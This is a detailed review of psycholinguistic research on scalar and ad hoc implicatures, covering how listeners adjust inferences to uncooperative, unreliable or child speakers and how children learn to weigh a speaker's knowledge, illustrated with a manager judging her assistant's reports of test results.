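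Since one player's gain was the other's loss, a careful participant should have treated the two cards as equally likely. The rival could beat anyone who leaned towards the implicature by saying "most" whenever the winning card showed only lamps. Knowing that the rival wanted them to lose weakened the inference, but participants as a group still leaned towards it.

The lean may have another cause. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous assume that people who derive no implicature will have no preference between the cards, but such people may still find "most of the objects are lamps" a better description of a card with a few other objects on it, much as a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin. The results from the group that faced the unrestricted rival don't rule this out, because doubts about the literal meaning would have hidden such a preference. A minority who took every description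 at face value could also have raised the average.

Dulcinati and Pouscoulous presented the game as a talk at XPrag (2017), a conference on experimental pragmatics, and their published account is a short abstract. It gives the results of the statistical tests but no percentages in the text, so we know that choices stayed above chance but not by how much. The drop has some independent support. Franke and colleagues report that in a 2013 game by Pryslopska, participants also chose the option matching the implicature less often when the speaker was uncooperative. They add that neither Pryslopska nor Dulcinati let participants work out the speaker's strategy. Participants may therefore have expected a rival who sometimes implicated the truth to stay unpredictable.

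### Whether a false implicature counts as a lie

Dulcinati and Pouscoulous suggest that participants trusted the truthful rival's implicatures because they thought the ban on lying also covered implicatures. But participants chose the card that fitted the implicature less often than they chose the correct card when the description fitted only one. If they had thought a false implicature was as much a lie as a false assertion, they should have been equally trusting in both kinds of round. So at most, they thought the ban covered implicatures partly or some of the time.

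Participants also relied more on implicatures from "some" and "most" than on ad hoc implicatures when the rival had to be truthful, but not when the partner was helpful. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous conclude that people are more inclined to consider it a lie when a speaker falsely implies "not all" than when a speaker conveys a false ad hoc implicature.

Most philosophers define lying as asserting something one believes to be false, which excludes false implicatures. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, asked 400 people whether they agreed. In one story, Kevin finds an empty cigarette packet and confronts his wife Sally, who smokes in secret. She replies, "Evelyn was here yesterday, and she is a smoker." Both statements are true, but the packet is Sally's. Participants judged the speaker to have lied in ten of fourteen stories about false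 implicatures. Their judgments closely followed how committed they thought the speaker was to what she implied. Being committed roughly meant that she couldn't plausibly deny having communicated it.

Wiegmann and colleagues discuss two cases that help explain the variation. In one, Rebecca asks Dennis whether he is going to a party, and he says, "I have to work." His reply makes sense as an answer only if he means that he isn't going, so he can hardly deny having meant it. In the other, a dying woman asks her doctor about her son, who has just been killed. The doctor replies, "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." This reply makes sense even if the doctor implies nothing about today. "Some of the tests passed" is like the doctor's reply, because it makes sense when read literally, so the assistant could deny having meant more.

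Studies of "some" fit this comparison. According to Franke and colleagues, Weissman and Terkourafi found in 2019 that people rated false implicatures from words like "some" as neither clearly lies nor clearly not lies. But people did count it as a lie to give too low a number, such as "three" when the answer was four. In 2012, Doran and colleagues asked people whether a sentence was true when its implicature was false. People treated the implicature as part of what the sentence said 53 per cent of the time for numbers and 32 per cent for words like "some" and "most".

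A manager who is sure that her assistant wouldn't lie may therefore also believe the "not all" that he implies, although he could imply it falsely and still think he had kept within the rules. The card game suggests that a ban on lying can have this effect, but Dulcinati and Pouscoulous report no direct comparison between the two groups that played with a rival. They report only that one group's choices were reliably above chance and the other's were not.

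### What the speaker meant and what is true

A participant who clicks on the card with only lamps may not have derived "not all", or may have derived it and thought it was a trap. To separate these possibilities, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati asked people about each in *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*. Each of the 425 participants read one version of one of five short stories, told from the participant's point of view. In one story, the participant is about to take an exam at work and asks a colleague who has just taken it whether all of the open questions must be answered. She says, "Some of the open answer questions must be answered." In the cooperative version, everyone in the company gets a bonus if enough employees pass. In the other version, only one person can pass, so the colleague gains if the participant fails.

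Participants then answered three yes-or-no questions: (1) Given what she told you, is it possible that all the open questions must be answered? (2) Did she mean that you don't need to answer them all? (3) Was she trying to mislead you?

When the colleague was a competitor, participants were more likely to think "all" was possible and much more likely to think she was trying to mislead them. But they were about as likely as the others to say she meant "not all" (p = 0.46). Pouscoulous and Dulcinati conclude that people derive implicatures equally often from cooperative and uncooperative speakers but believe them less often when the speaker is uncooperative.

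Their evidence that people derive implicatures equally often is weaker than it looks. Data that show no significant difference may still be compatible with a sizeable one. Assuming the two groups were about the same size, we can estimate from the published statistics that the observed difference in what people thought she meant was at most 4 percentage points, but a true difference of as much as 13 points would not be surprising in a sample of 425. To support the claim of equality, the researchers would have had to decide which differences were too small to matter and show that the data excluded anything larger. This study, too, was published as a conference abstract, which reports no such test.

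In these data, motive probably affected what people believed more than how they interpreted the statement. On the same assumption, the difference in whether people thought "all" was possible was probably more than 20 points and could have been as large as 29.

People also answered the question about what the colleague meant only after the experimenters had asked them to consider "all". Someone who hadn't derived "not all" while reading could have worked out her intent at that point. The answers therefore show that people can recognise a misleading implicature when asked about it, which is easier than spotting one in conversation. The vigilance account is about individuals who both thought she meant "not all" and considered "all" possible, but the abstract compares groups and doesn't report how many such individuals there were.

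### Kind motives

Speakers can also avoid "all" out of kindness. In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) asked people to imagine giving a speech to a small audience. Someone who was there then told them either that "some people hated your speech" or that "some people loved your speech". In the first case, 42 per cent thought everybody might have hated it; in the second, 17 per cent thought everybody might have loved it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to infer "not all" when the news is unpleasant.

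Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, objected that the question measures what people believe rather than what they think Denise meant. Someone might understand her to mean that not everybody hated the speech, but suspect she was being tactful. Other results from Bonnefon and colleagues fit this explanation. People thought a speaker who knew the reaction was unanimous would be more likely to say "some" if everybody had hated the speech than if everybody had loved it. They rated "some" as inaccurate and dishonest in both cases, but as nice and considerate only when everybody had hated it.

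Mazzarella and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, showing Denise's remark and the question on separate screens so they could time each one. In the second experiment, they also told participants that Denise had spoken to everyone in the audience afterwards.

| Remark | Thought "everybody" was possible, first experiment | Thought "everybody" was possible, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people hated your speech" | 45% | 45% |
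| "Some people loved your speech" | 32% | 12.5% |

Denise would gladly have said that everybody loved the speech, so once people knew she had asked everyone, few thought it possible that everybody had loved it. She might well have kept quiet if everybody had hated it, however thoroughly she had asked. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mazzarella and colleagues also changed what the participant wanted to find out. In the first experiment, the participant was thinking of giving the speech again. The word "hated" was discouraging enough by itself, and only 7 per cent thought Denise meant that they should give it again, so they had little reason to wonder whether she meant some or all. In the second experiment, the participant wanted to know how the audience had reacted, so the difference between some and all mattered more.

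The timings give some support to the idea that people understood "not all" and then doubted it. In the second experiment, people spent about three seconds reading Denise's remark, regardless of whether it was pleasant or how they later answered. Those who concluded that everybody might have hated the speech took 5.6 seconds to answer the question, compared with 4.6 seconds for those who said no. For "loved", the times were 4.4 and 4.6 seconds. The extra time thus came when people were deciding what to believe. But the difference between "hated" and "loved" in the gap between the two answer times narrowly missed significance in both experiments (p = 0.06 and 0.08), though another analysis of the second experiment found an effect (p = 0.03). Each person also read only one remark, so the experiments could easily have missed a small difference in how long it took to understand.

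### What speakers expect of a wary listener

The choices of speakers who want to mislead show how they think listeners will interpret them. Franke and colleagues had 103 people describe cards to a simulated guesser they believed was another participant. The guesser had to find the card with a green border but could not see the borders. Participants completed the sentence "The green card is the card where ..." by choosing one of three endings. The goal of 39 participants was to help the guesser, while the other 64 won if the guesser chose the card with a red border.

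In one round, every object on the green card was a key and some were pink, while every object on the red card was pink and some were keys. A participant who chose "some of the objects are keys" was telling the truth about the green card, but the implicature "not all" pointed to the red one. "Some of the objects are pink" pointed to the green card, and the remaining option favoured neither. Other rounds used numbers or ad hoc implicatures. For example, "all of the objects in the top row are kites" suggests that the bottom row is different. Some rounds offered only literal descriptions, so a participant who wanted to point to the red card had to lie.

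Before this, participants practised for 18 rounds with literal descriptions only. Among those playing against the guesser, 33 had a guesser who believed every description and 31 had one who always chose the opposite card. To win, the first group had to describe the red card, while the second had to describe the green card and rely on the guesser to reject the description.

Participants who had learned this during practice chose the winning ending most often in the main game, including when it used an implicature. They did so as reliably for numbers as for literal descriptions, but generally less often for "some" and ad hoc implicatures. However, the participants who seemed most inclined to expect implicatures in a later test showed no reliable difference between any of the five kinds of description when they played against a believing guesser. There were only 25 of these participants across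 all three conditions, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

These speakers expected an opponent to infer "not all" from "some". If they had expected a literal reading, saying "some of the objects are keys" would have been useless, since it was true of both cards. The choices against the suspicious guesser seem even more revealing, because a participant who said "some of the objects are pink" could win only if the guesser understood "not all", distrusted it and picked the card where everything was pink. On the vigilance account, a listener also understands "not all" and distrusts it, but this guesser goes further and believes the opposite.

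However, someone who forgot about the rivalry and simply described the green card would have made the same choices. Franke and colleagues argue that success in the practice rounds rules this out, but describing the green card every time would also have succeeded in the practice rounds against the suspicious guesser. The choices against the believing guesser are better evidence, because there participants had to describe the card the guesser was not looking for.

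The test of whether participants had learned was also easy to pass. They needed to choose the winning ending in only half of the practice rounds, and someone picking at random between the green and red endings would pass about 59 per cent of the time. The same share of competing participants passed (38 of 64). They can't all have been guessing, since those who passed went on to play well in the main game and those who failed did not. But some of the people the researchers classed as learners may have passed by luck.

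Speakers may also stop trying to mislead a listener who seems wary. Franke and colleagues describe a study by Ransom and others in which people gave true visual hints to a competitor who didn't know whether they were trying to help. People tended to give misleading hints when they expected the competitor to trust them, and uninformative ones when they expected suspicion. In an earlier game by Montague and others, the competitor could check whether a hint was false, and people preferred misleading hints to false ones.

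### Weighing the two predictions

The card game results count against the prediction that people derive no implicatures from an uncooperative speaker. If that were right, participants would have had to guess between the cards when both fitted a truthful rival's description, and speakers would have gained nothing by using "some" to mislead a guesser who believed them. The story study also counts against the prediction, and it challenges the idea that a listener must trust the speaker to work out what she implicates. It doesn't count against Grice's definition of implicature, because the competing colleague hid her lack of cooperation.

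The vigilance account does better, but the grammatical account explains the card game at least as well. If grammar can add "not all" to the sentence, a rival who says "most" about a card with only lamps may be saying something false, which the rules forbid. Participants would then have reason to trust "not all" only when the rival couldn't lie. Since the sentence can also have its plain meaning, they should trust "not all" less than an unambiguous description, as they did. Fox's contestants trust the game-show host in much the same way.

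A study of American voters fits less well with the claim that distrust affects only belief. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, showed 120 Republicans and Democrats short statements attributed to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants were asked whether, according to the speaker, a word such as "likely" meant "likely but not certain". They said yes more often for their own party's candidate, by 14 percentage points on average. Because the question was about what the speaker meant, the vigilance account would predict little or no difference. Gotzner leaves open whether people derived fewer implicatures from the opposing candidate's statements or were less willing to accept them, and participants may not have distinguished the two when answering.

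Even so, people drew the inference 19 points more often for the opposing candidate than participants in an earlier study had for speakers called John or Mary. Gotzner suggests that politicians' high status makes people readily look for implied meaning in what they say. The participants in the two studies may have differed in other ways. But if the comparison holds, people can oppose a speaker politically and still infer more from her words than from a stranger's.

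In the card games and the exam story, the researchers told participants why the speaker might want them to be wrong. Denise's listeners weren't told that she was being tactful, but they could work it out from the word "hated", because people often soften bad news.

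## How listeners adjust to a particular speaker's habits

People can also find out what a speaker is like by listening to her. In an exposure experiment, one group hears a speaker use words in an unusual way, and researchers measure how the group interprets her other sentences. A second group hears those other sentences from someone who talks normally. If the two groups interpret the sentences differently, the listeners have probably learned something about the speaker.

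### "The tall cup"

Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, used adjectives rather than "some". A person who hears "Pick up the tall cup" usually infers that there is also a shorter cup, since "the cup" would otherwise have been enough. Here the listener asks why the speaker said so much, rather than why he said so little, as with "some". Both inferences depend on the speaker fitting his words to the situation.

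Participants looked at four objects while a camera tracked their eyes. One display held a tall cup, an unusually tall pitcher, a short cup and an unrelated object. On hearing "tall", a listener who takes the word literally might look at either the tall cup or the pitcher. If she draws the contrast inference, she will favour the tall cup, because only it has a shorter counterpart. For comparison, the researchers sometimes replaced the short cup with another unrelated object.

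Fifteen people heard a reliable speaker. The other sixteen learned that their speaker had an "impairment that caused language and social problems". He also got eight names or locations wrong, calling a toothbrush a hairbrush, for example, and used an adjective in 197 of the 234 descriptions that didn't need one.

The short cup helped people find the tall one only when the speaker was reliable. People in both groups were about equally quick to look towards the tall objects, so those who heard the unreliable speaker were still using the literal meaning of "tall" and had dropped only the inference. The evidence was thin, though, because the difference between the groups for size adjectives was statistically reliable across participants but not across the ten test items (p = 0.17).

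Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, repeated the experiment on a computer with recorded speech and 48 students. They found the same pattern, this time with a clear statistical difference between the groups. Dropping the inference slowed participants only slightly. They took an average of 2,964 milliseconds to click on the right picture with the reliable speaker and 3,139 with the unreliable one, because the noun came right after the adjective and made clear which object he meant. But when the manager hears "some of the tests passed", no later word makes clear whether all of them did.

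### Description or exposure

In both experiments, people who listened to the unreliable speaker's odd speech had also read or heard that he was impaired. In a one-page early report, *The Effect of Speaker-Specific Information in On-Line Pragmatic Inferencing*, Grodner and Sedivy (2003) thought the speech mattered more than the description. Their later follow-up suggested the opposite. They left out the description and the obvious mistakes but kept the unnecessary adjectives, and people still drew the contrast inference. With at most 19 people in each group, though, the follow-up could have missed a moderate weakening of the inference.

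Gardner and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 new students, who heard the odd speech but were not told of any impairment. Of the 32 filler instructions, 24 contained an unnecessary adjective, four said too little to identify the object and four used the wrong noun. These students didn't draw the contrast inference either, and their eye movements did not differ reliably from those of the group told about the impairment. According to *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025), Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) also showed that sufficient exposure alone can have this effect.

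The wrong nouns might explain why exposure worked for Gardner and colleagues but not in the earlier follow-up. When Grodner and Sedivy asked whether anything had seemed unusual in their main experiment, participants often mentioned the mislabelled objects and impossible locations, but hardly ever the unnecessary adjectives. Perhaps listeners need to notice an obvious mistake before they reconsider a speaker's subtler choices.

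One of Gardner and colleagues' analyses counts against this explanation. The inference seemed to be missing from the first test sentence onwards, and before that sentence participants had heard only unnecessary adjectives. The researchers count nine or ten sentences with such adjectives by that point, but they also report that the second group's introductory video showed the speaker talking normally, which would leave only five or six. They hadn't planned this analysis and present it as preliminary.

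The description may still matter in other cases. Listeners usually take "um" as a sign that something hard to name is coming, but in work by Arnold, Hudson-Kam and Tanenhaus, cited by Gardner and colleagues, they stopped doing so when they believed that the speaker had trouble recognising objects. For the contrast inference, exposure can clearly be enough. Neither Grodner and Sedivy nor Gardner and colleagues tested a speaker who was described as impaired but talked normally, so their experiments can't show what the description does by itself.

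### From one word to a way of talking

Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that listeners generalise a speaker's habits beyond the particular words they have heard. In one version, as Gardner and colleagues describe it, participants saw a large cup and a small one and heard one person ask for "the large cup" and another just for "the cup". They then read an instruction to click on "the green cup" when both cups were green. They tended to attribute it to the person who had said too little before, although that person had never used a colour word. Saying too little is closer to the case of "some" than adding an unnecessary adjective such as "tall", because a speaker who says "some" when all the tests passed has also said too little.

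People can learn a speaker's habits without thinking that anything is wrong with the speaker. Mayn and colleagues describe an experiment by Schuster and Degen in which two speakers used words such as "might" and "probably" differently, and participants came to interpret the words according to who was speaking. In Schuster and Degen's model, speakers differ in how likely something has to be before they will call it "probable". Listeners are at first unsure where a speaker sets these thresholds, so they average over the possibilities. If the manager learns that her assistant says "probably" only when he is nearly certain, she will draw a stronger conclusion from the word than she did before.

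Listeners also have expectations about speakers they have never heard. In *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, Wu and Cai (2026) distinguish the effects of knowing an individual from those of expectations about a social group. They propose that listeners start with expectations about the group and refine their impression of the speaker as the person talks. Mayn and colleagues report an example of group expectations from Beltrama and Schwarz, who found that people interpreted prices and times more precisely when they came from a "nerdy" character than from a "chill" one.

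### Messages from a four-year-old

Mayn and colleagues tested whether people draw weaker inferences from someone who may not reason well enough to choose the best message. Participants saw three coloured shapes and a message, supposedly from someone in an earlier study, that named a colour or a shape. The sender could not say "square" or "blue". In a critical trial, the message might be "red" when the display contained a red square and a red triangle. A sender who meant the triangle could have said "triangle", so "red" suggests the square. Participants divided 100 points among the three shapes according to how likely they thought the sender was to mean each one.

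Some participants believed an adult had sent the messages, and others believed the sender was a four-year-old from a local kindergarten. The table shows the average number of points they put on the shape that the implicature favours. A score of 50 would indicate a purely literal reading.

| Supposed sender | First experiment (79 people) | Second experiment (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 70.7 |
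| Four-year-old | 57.3 | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the cover story had the children sending messages to an alien, which may itself have made participants less inclined to look for implicatures. The second experiment replaced the alien with a photograph of a child, and the difference shrank from 13.5 points to 8.5. With neither the alien nor the photograph, Mayn and colleagues found only a trend. Reading that the sender was four years old apparently had little effect unless something helped participants picture the child.

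To model this, Mayn and colleagues let λ stand for the listener's confidence that the sender chooses the best message. Otherwise the sender picks at random among the messages that are true. If the sender means the square, "red" is the only message available. If she means the triangle, a careful sender never says "red" and a random one says it half the time. With no other reason to favour either shape, this gives

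P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ)

The probability of the square is 1 when λ is 1 and falls only to 2/3 when λ is 0, because even a child who picks true messages at random would say "red" twice as often for the square as for the triangle. But when the sender was a child, participants gave the square fewer than 67 points on average, which no value of λ can explain. Some of those who explained their answers also miscalculated. One thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the child had gone by colour alone. If that participant had given the triangle 25 points to match, that would have been too many, because under the model a λ of 0.75 gives the triangle only 11.

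Mayn and colleagues think the likelier explanation for most of the low ratings is that people reason less deeply when they imagine a child. In the first experiment, 59 per cent of participants with a child sender explained their answer as a guess between the two shapes, compared with about 41 per cent of those with an adult. In the second, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, so this evidence is weak. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, suggests that listeners may also be less willing to make the effort to work out implicatures when a speaker seems uncooperative. If so, people with a low opinion of a speaker could pay less attention to what she is trying to convey, and listeners who have stopped working out implicatures are less likely to notice a misleading one.

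### Habit, carelessness or concealment

Suppose the manager finds in the log that all forty tests had passed on a day when her assistant said "some". He may use "some" to mean "at least some", as logicians do, in which case she needs to reinterpret his words. He may have glanced at the first page and answered carelessly, in which case she needs to ask him to check. Or he may have said "some" because he wanted his extra week, which is the only one of the three explanations that gives her reason to distrust him.

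The listener may not be able to tell from "some" alone whether the speaker said it from habit or to get his week. If he says "some" whenever it is true, she learns only that it is true, whatever his reason. If he picks carelessly among true statements, "some" is still slight evidence against "all", because he would sometimes have said "all" if it were true.

The explanations predict different things about the assistant's other answers. If "some" is a habit, he will also use it when nothing is at stake, and he will answer plainly if she asks whether all the tests passed. If he is careless, some of his mistakes will work against him. If he is hiding something, he will say "some" when it suits him, and he may evade a direct question too. Gardner and colleagues describe a similar problem with pronunciation. If a speaker says "shigarette" with a pen in her mouth, a listener has no reason to expect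 that pronunciation once the pen is gone.

The participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect that the speaker was hiding something. The speaker who overused adjectives gained nothing if participants looked at the wrong cup. In Mayn and colleagues' game, people who doubted an adult sender wrote things like "They may have rushed and not noticed", while those who doubted a child mostly questioned the child's ability. None of the quoted explanations suggests that the sender wanted to mislead them. These experiments show that people suspend inferences when a speaker seems odd, hurried or very young, which is different from noticing that a competent speaker is misleading them.

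Research by Ip and Papafragou, which Mayn and colleagues summarise, connects habits of speech with trust. When a native speaker said too little, people thought it was intentional and considered the speaker untrustworthy. They were less inclined to distrust a non-native speaker who said the same thing, presumably because they blamed the speaker's limited command of the language. A fluent assistant has no such excuse, but his manager will look for an explanation only if she finds out that he said too little.

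### When the listener can't see the cups

In the adjective experiments and the shape game, participants could see everything the speaker was describing. When they heard "the tall cup" and saw only one cup, they knew at once that the adjective was unnecessary. The manager can't see the results, so she can't tell whether "some" is careful, habitual or misleading.

She could still learn something by counting how often the speaker says "some" and how often "all". Suppose the listener in the earlier apple example again starts with a trust of 0.50, but never sees the apples. The speaker describes one new set of three apples after another to him, always saying "some" and never "all". If all three are red in a third of the sets that contain any red apples, his trust will fall to about 0.20 after five reports, because a helpful speaker would probably have said "all" by then. If all three are red in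 only a tenth of those sets, his trust will take about eighteen reports to fall that far.

Counting the assistant's answers can't show the manager whether he is hiding anything, because an assistant who says "some" purely out of habit would give the same answers. Counting also requires her to know how often all the tests pass, and she would need to have read the logs to know that.

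## When children take the speaker's knowledge and reliability into account

Children of four or five are still learning both to draw implicatures and to work out what other people know. If listeners infer "not all" from "some" by reasoning about the speaker's mind, a child who can draw the inference should also recognize when the speaker knows too little to justify it. If grammar or habit can supply "not all" without such reasoning, some children should be able to draw the inference but not recognize when the speaker knows too little.

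### Some of the horses

Papafragou and Musolino (2003) found that five-year-olds, unlike adults, accept "Some of the horses jumped over the fence" as a good description of a scene in which all the horses jumped. *The development of scalar implicatures* (Papafragou, 2023) cites a 2001 study by Noveck in which ten-year-olds had similar trouble with "Some giraffes have long necks."

One explanation is that children don't think of "all". A child who hears "some" can't ask why the speaker avoided the stronger word unless she thinks of that word. In support of this, Kampa notes in *The Role of Epistemic Reasoning in Pragmatic Development* (2021) that children do better when experimenters make the alternative easier to think of. They also do better on ad hoc scales, where the alternative is often visible. Stiller, Goodman and Frank (2015) found that four-year-olds and some three-year-olds draw ad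 hoc implicatures. For instance, young children asked for the card with apples can pick the one showing only apples over the one showing apples and pears.

The rival explanation is that children don't reason about the speaker. Their success with the apple cards shows that they can go beyond the literal meaning, but it is only weak evidence that they consider what the speaker knows, because the speaker in these games can see everything the child sees.

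Children may also understand the inference better than their answers suggest. In work by Katsos and Bishop, which Kampa cites, children did better when they could choose from more than two answers. A child who has to call the sentence about the horses right or wrong may accept it because it is true.

In *Group Construal and Preschoolers’ Generation of Scalar Implicatures*, Eliatamby and Prasada (2026) found that four- and five-year-olds more readily understood "some" as "some but not all" when there were many objects, which people tend to see as a group, or when the experimenters called a few objects a "family". The experimenters changed nothing about the speaker. Perhaps children have to see the objects as a whole before "all of them" becomes an obvious thing to say. This favours the first explanation, though children might need to think about the speaker as well.

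### Who said that?

In 2016, Hochstein, Bale, Fox and Barner tested whether four- and five-year-olds could connect a vague statement with an ignorant speaker. As Kampa describes the task, a toy animal stole something in front of two action figures, one of them blindfolded, and called out, "Look, an orange and a banana! Look what I'm taking!" The children had to decide which figure had said that the animal took "an orange or a banana". Five-year-olds could do this, and four-year-olds couldn't. (The later study of autistic adolescents used a similar task.)

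Yet the five-year-olds failed a parallel test of whether "or" suggests "not both". A child can work out that the speaker doesn't know which fruit the animal took by comparing the sentence with "an orange" and "a banana", which are both already in it. But to conclude "not both", she has to think of "and", which isn't. Since the five-year-olds could apparently reason about what a speaker knew, Hochstein and her co-authors attributed the failure to difficulty in thinking of "and".

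Barner and others reported the reverse pattern in 2018. The four-year-olds in their study drew ad hoc implicatures but couldn't match the "or" sentence to the blindfolded figure. This is awkward for Grice's account, because an ignorance inference should require only part of the reasoning that an implicature does, so children should not find it harder, as Wilson, Lawrence and Katsos (2022) explain in *The Role of Perspective-Taking in Children's Quantity Implicatures*. But Kampa points out that young children have trouble with "or" itself, and that they may not see how a blindfolded figure could know enough to say even "an orange or a banana".

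Papafragou, Friedberg and Cohen (2018), in *The Role of Speaker Knowledge in Children's Pragmatic Inferences*, tested "some" and "all" instead of "or". They showed 32 four-year-olds and 32 five-year-olds videos of a girl colouring a star. One observer watched her throughout, and another fell asleep partway through. The children then heard that the girl had coloured "all" or "some" of the star and had to say which observer was speaking. Both age groups matched "all" to the observer who had stayed awake. With "some", only the five-year-olds did better than chance, choosing correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Four-year-olds improved when the researchers made it easier to judge what the observers knew.

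### Two boxes

Perhaps the four-year-olds had failed because they had to follow a scene while remembering who had seen what. Kampa and Papafragou (2017), in *Gricean epistemic reasoning in 4-year-olds*, replaced the scene with two photographs of the same girl sitting behind a box with two compartments. Both boxes contained, for example, a spoon and a bowl, and the child could see both objects in each photograph. The girl could see both objects in one photograph, but in the other a barrier hid the bowl from her. The child heard "I see a spoon and a bowl" or just "I see a spoon" and had to say which box the girl was talking about.

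Kampa and Papafragou published a full set of experiments in 2020, which Kampa's dissertation reproduces. Participants passed if they chose correctly in at least three of four trials. For the longer sentence, the correct choice was the open box, and 25 of 26 four-year-olds passed. For "I see a spoon", the correct choice was the box with the barrier, and 19 of the 26 four-year-olds passed, as did 25 of 26 five-year-olds and all 26 adults. The researchers left out six other four-year-olds who had said twice that the girl knew what was behind the barrier, so the result shows what four-year-olds can do once they understand what she knows.

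In a second experiment, a cartoon pig first asked the girl, "Do you see a spoon and a bowl?", so the children heard the alternative before she answered. For the shorter sentence, 15 of 20 children aged 4 to 4½ passed, as did 18 of 20 aged 4½ to 5. These results are somewhat better than those of the first experiment, but the children were different, and the researchers had also begun correcting those who misunderstood the barrier.

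Children could choose the box with the barrier without drawing an implicature. They might simply pick the other box when they hear the shorter sentence, or reason that a girl who can see only a spoon is more likely to mention it. Kampa argues against both possibilities using a third experiment, in which the girl circled pictures of what she saw instead of naming it. The same shortcuts should have worked there, but only 11 of 23 four-year-olds and 16 of 23 five-year-olds passed when she circled one object. However, Kampa also suggests that children may not have understood circling one thing as leaving out another. If so, they may not have noticed the contrast that the shortcuts depend on, and they could still have used the shortcuts with sentences.

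Wilson and colleagues also suggest that the children may have noticed that "I see a spoon" is a poor description of what is in the open box and ruled that box out. That takes some sense of how informative a description should be, but it doesn't require working out what the girl meant. Porrini and colleagues' objection to contrasting two kinds of speaker applies here too, since the children saw the two views side by side.

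Kampa also measured brain activity during a version of the box task, using light sensors on the head. Among the children who passed, one subgroup showed activity in frontal regions similar to that of adults, while another showed no shared pattern. Children may reach the right answer in more than one way, although we can't tell from brain activity alone what reasoning they used.

### The card the puppet can't see

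Wilson and colleagues tested whether children could refrain from drawing an implicature when the speaker is missing a fact, which is closer to what a doubtful listener has to do. They used the card game that Katsos and colleagues later gave to adults, with a puppet as the speaker. In the critical trials, the puppet asked for "the card with pears". Only the child could see the card with just pears, so the puppet must have meant the card with pears and bananas.

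To pass, a participant had to choose correctly in at least five of six trials of each kind.

| Cards with pears in the display | Children aged 5–6 who passed | Children aged 5–7 who passed | Adults who passed, first experiment | Adults who passed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pears only and pears with another fruit, both visible to the puppet | 33 of 33 | 23 of 25 | 35 of 36 | 18 of 18 |
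| Two identical cards, one hidden from the puppet | 14 of 33 | 20 of 25 | 36 of 36 | 17 of 18 |
| Pears with bananas visible to the puppet; pears only hidden from him | 4 of 33 | 8 of 25 | 27 of 36 | 14 of 18 |

The experimenter asked the children every four trials what the puppet could see, and in the second experiment, at least, they consistently answered correctly. All the children in the analysis also passed a standard test of whether they understood that someone else can hold a false belief. They could draw the implicature and keep track of the puppet's view, but most didn't combine the two.

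Flaws in the first experiment might have led children towards the hidden card. In the warm-up game they had described that card to the puppet, and in the critical trials it showed five pears while the correct card showed three. Wilson and colleagues changed the warm-up and the numbers of fruit for the second experiment. Children then did much better with two identical cards, but about two thirds still failed the critical trials. The second group was also slightly older, although within that group older children did no better than younger ones.

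In both experiments, every child who passed the critical trials also passed the trials with two identical cards. Children therefore seem to be able to use a speaker's view to choose between equally good cards before they can use it to avoid drawing an implicature. Katsos and colleagues suggest that a tie between two cards makes adults think again, and the same may be true of children.

### Why the results conflict

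Differences between the two tasks may explain why most four-year-olds pass the box task while most six-year-olds fail the card task. In the box task, the child chooses between two views of the same girl. Both boxes look the same to the child, so what she can see herself gives her no basis for choosing. In the card task, relying on what she can see leads her to a wrong answer that looks right. The box task is also shorter, with eight trials of two kinds, compared with 24 trials of four kinds in the card task.

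Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which of these differences matters. They conclude that, at least in tasks like theirs, children learn to draw implicatures and to follow another person's view as separate skills, and only later learn to combine them. They also mention an explanation that would preserve more of Grice's account. Children may reason about the speaker but start from the competence assumption, that the speaker knows what they themselves know, and fail to revise it. Such a child would give the same answers as one who never thought about the puppet.

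Children may therefore fail to think of the alternative in some tasks and fail to consider the speaker in others. A five-year-old who accepts "some of the horses" may need a reminder of "all". A six-year-old who picks the hidden pears doesn't need that reminder, since the cards are in front of her, but she has to remember what the puppet can't see.

### Teachers who leave things out

Children also have to learn that a speaker who knows the facts may not share them. Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz (2014) had six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy and then watch a teacher demonstrate one of its functions. The children rated the teacher lower when the toy had other functions he hadn't shown than when it had only that one. When a teacher who had left things out introduced a new toy, children explored it more widely, as if they suspected there was more to find.

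The manager would have to do something similar. Once the child has learned that the teacher is unreliable, she checks the next toy for herself. But she could learn this only because she had explored the first toy.

Younger children seem to need a better teacher for comparison when they judge one who leaves information out. Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children rate one teacher who gave full information and another who left some out. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the two differently whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. When 32 four-year-olds saw both teachers and then chose between them, they preferred the informative one. This resembles young children's difficulty with "some", since they may not notice what a teacher left out until they have seen what he could have done.

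We can't tell from a low rating whether a child thinks the teacher was careless, forgetful or dishonest. Mascaro and Sperber's 2009 study tested more directly how children respond to bad intentions. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. At about four, children understood that what a known liar told them was false. At about the same age, some could also work out that a statement was a lie when they were told only that the speaker wanted to deceive them, and children kept improving at this until about six.

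### Ignorance, omission and deceit

The order in which children come to notice ignorance, penalise omission and expect deceit depends on the task. On the easiest tasks, all three abilities appear at around four, when children can choose the box with the barrier, prefer the more informative teacher and disbelieve a known liar. On harder tasks, children penalise omission before they allow for ignorance. At six or seven, they reliably penalise a teacher's omissions in their ratings without first seeing a better teacher, but most still draw an implicature from the puppet's statement when they should withhold it.

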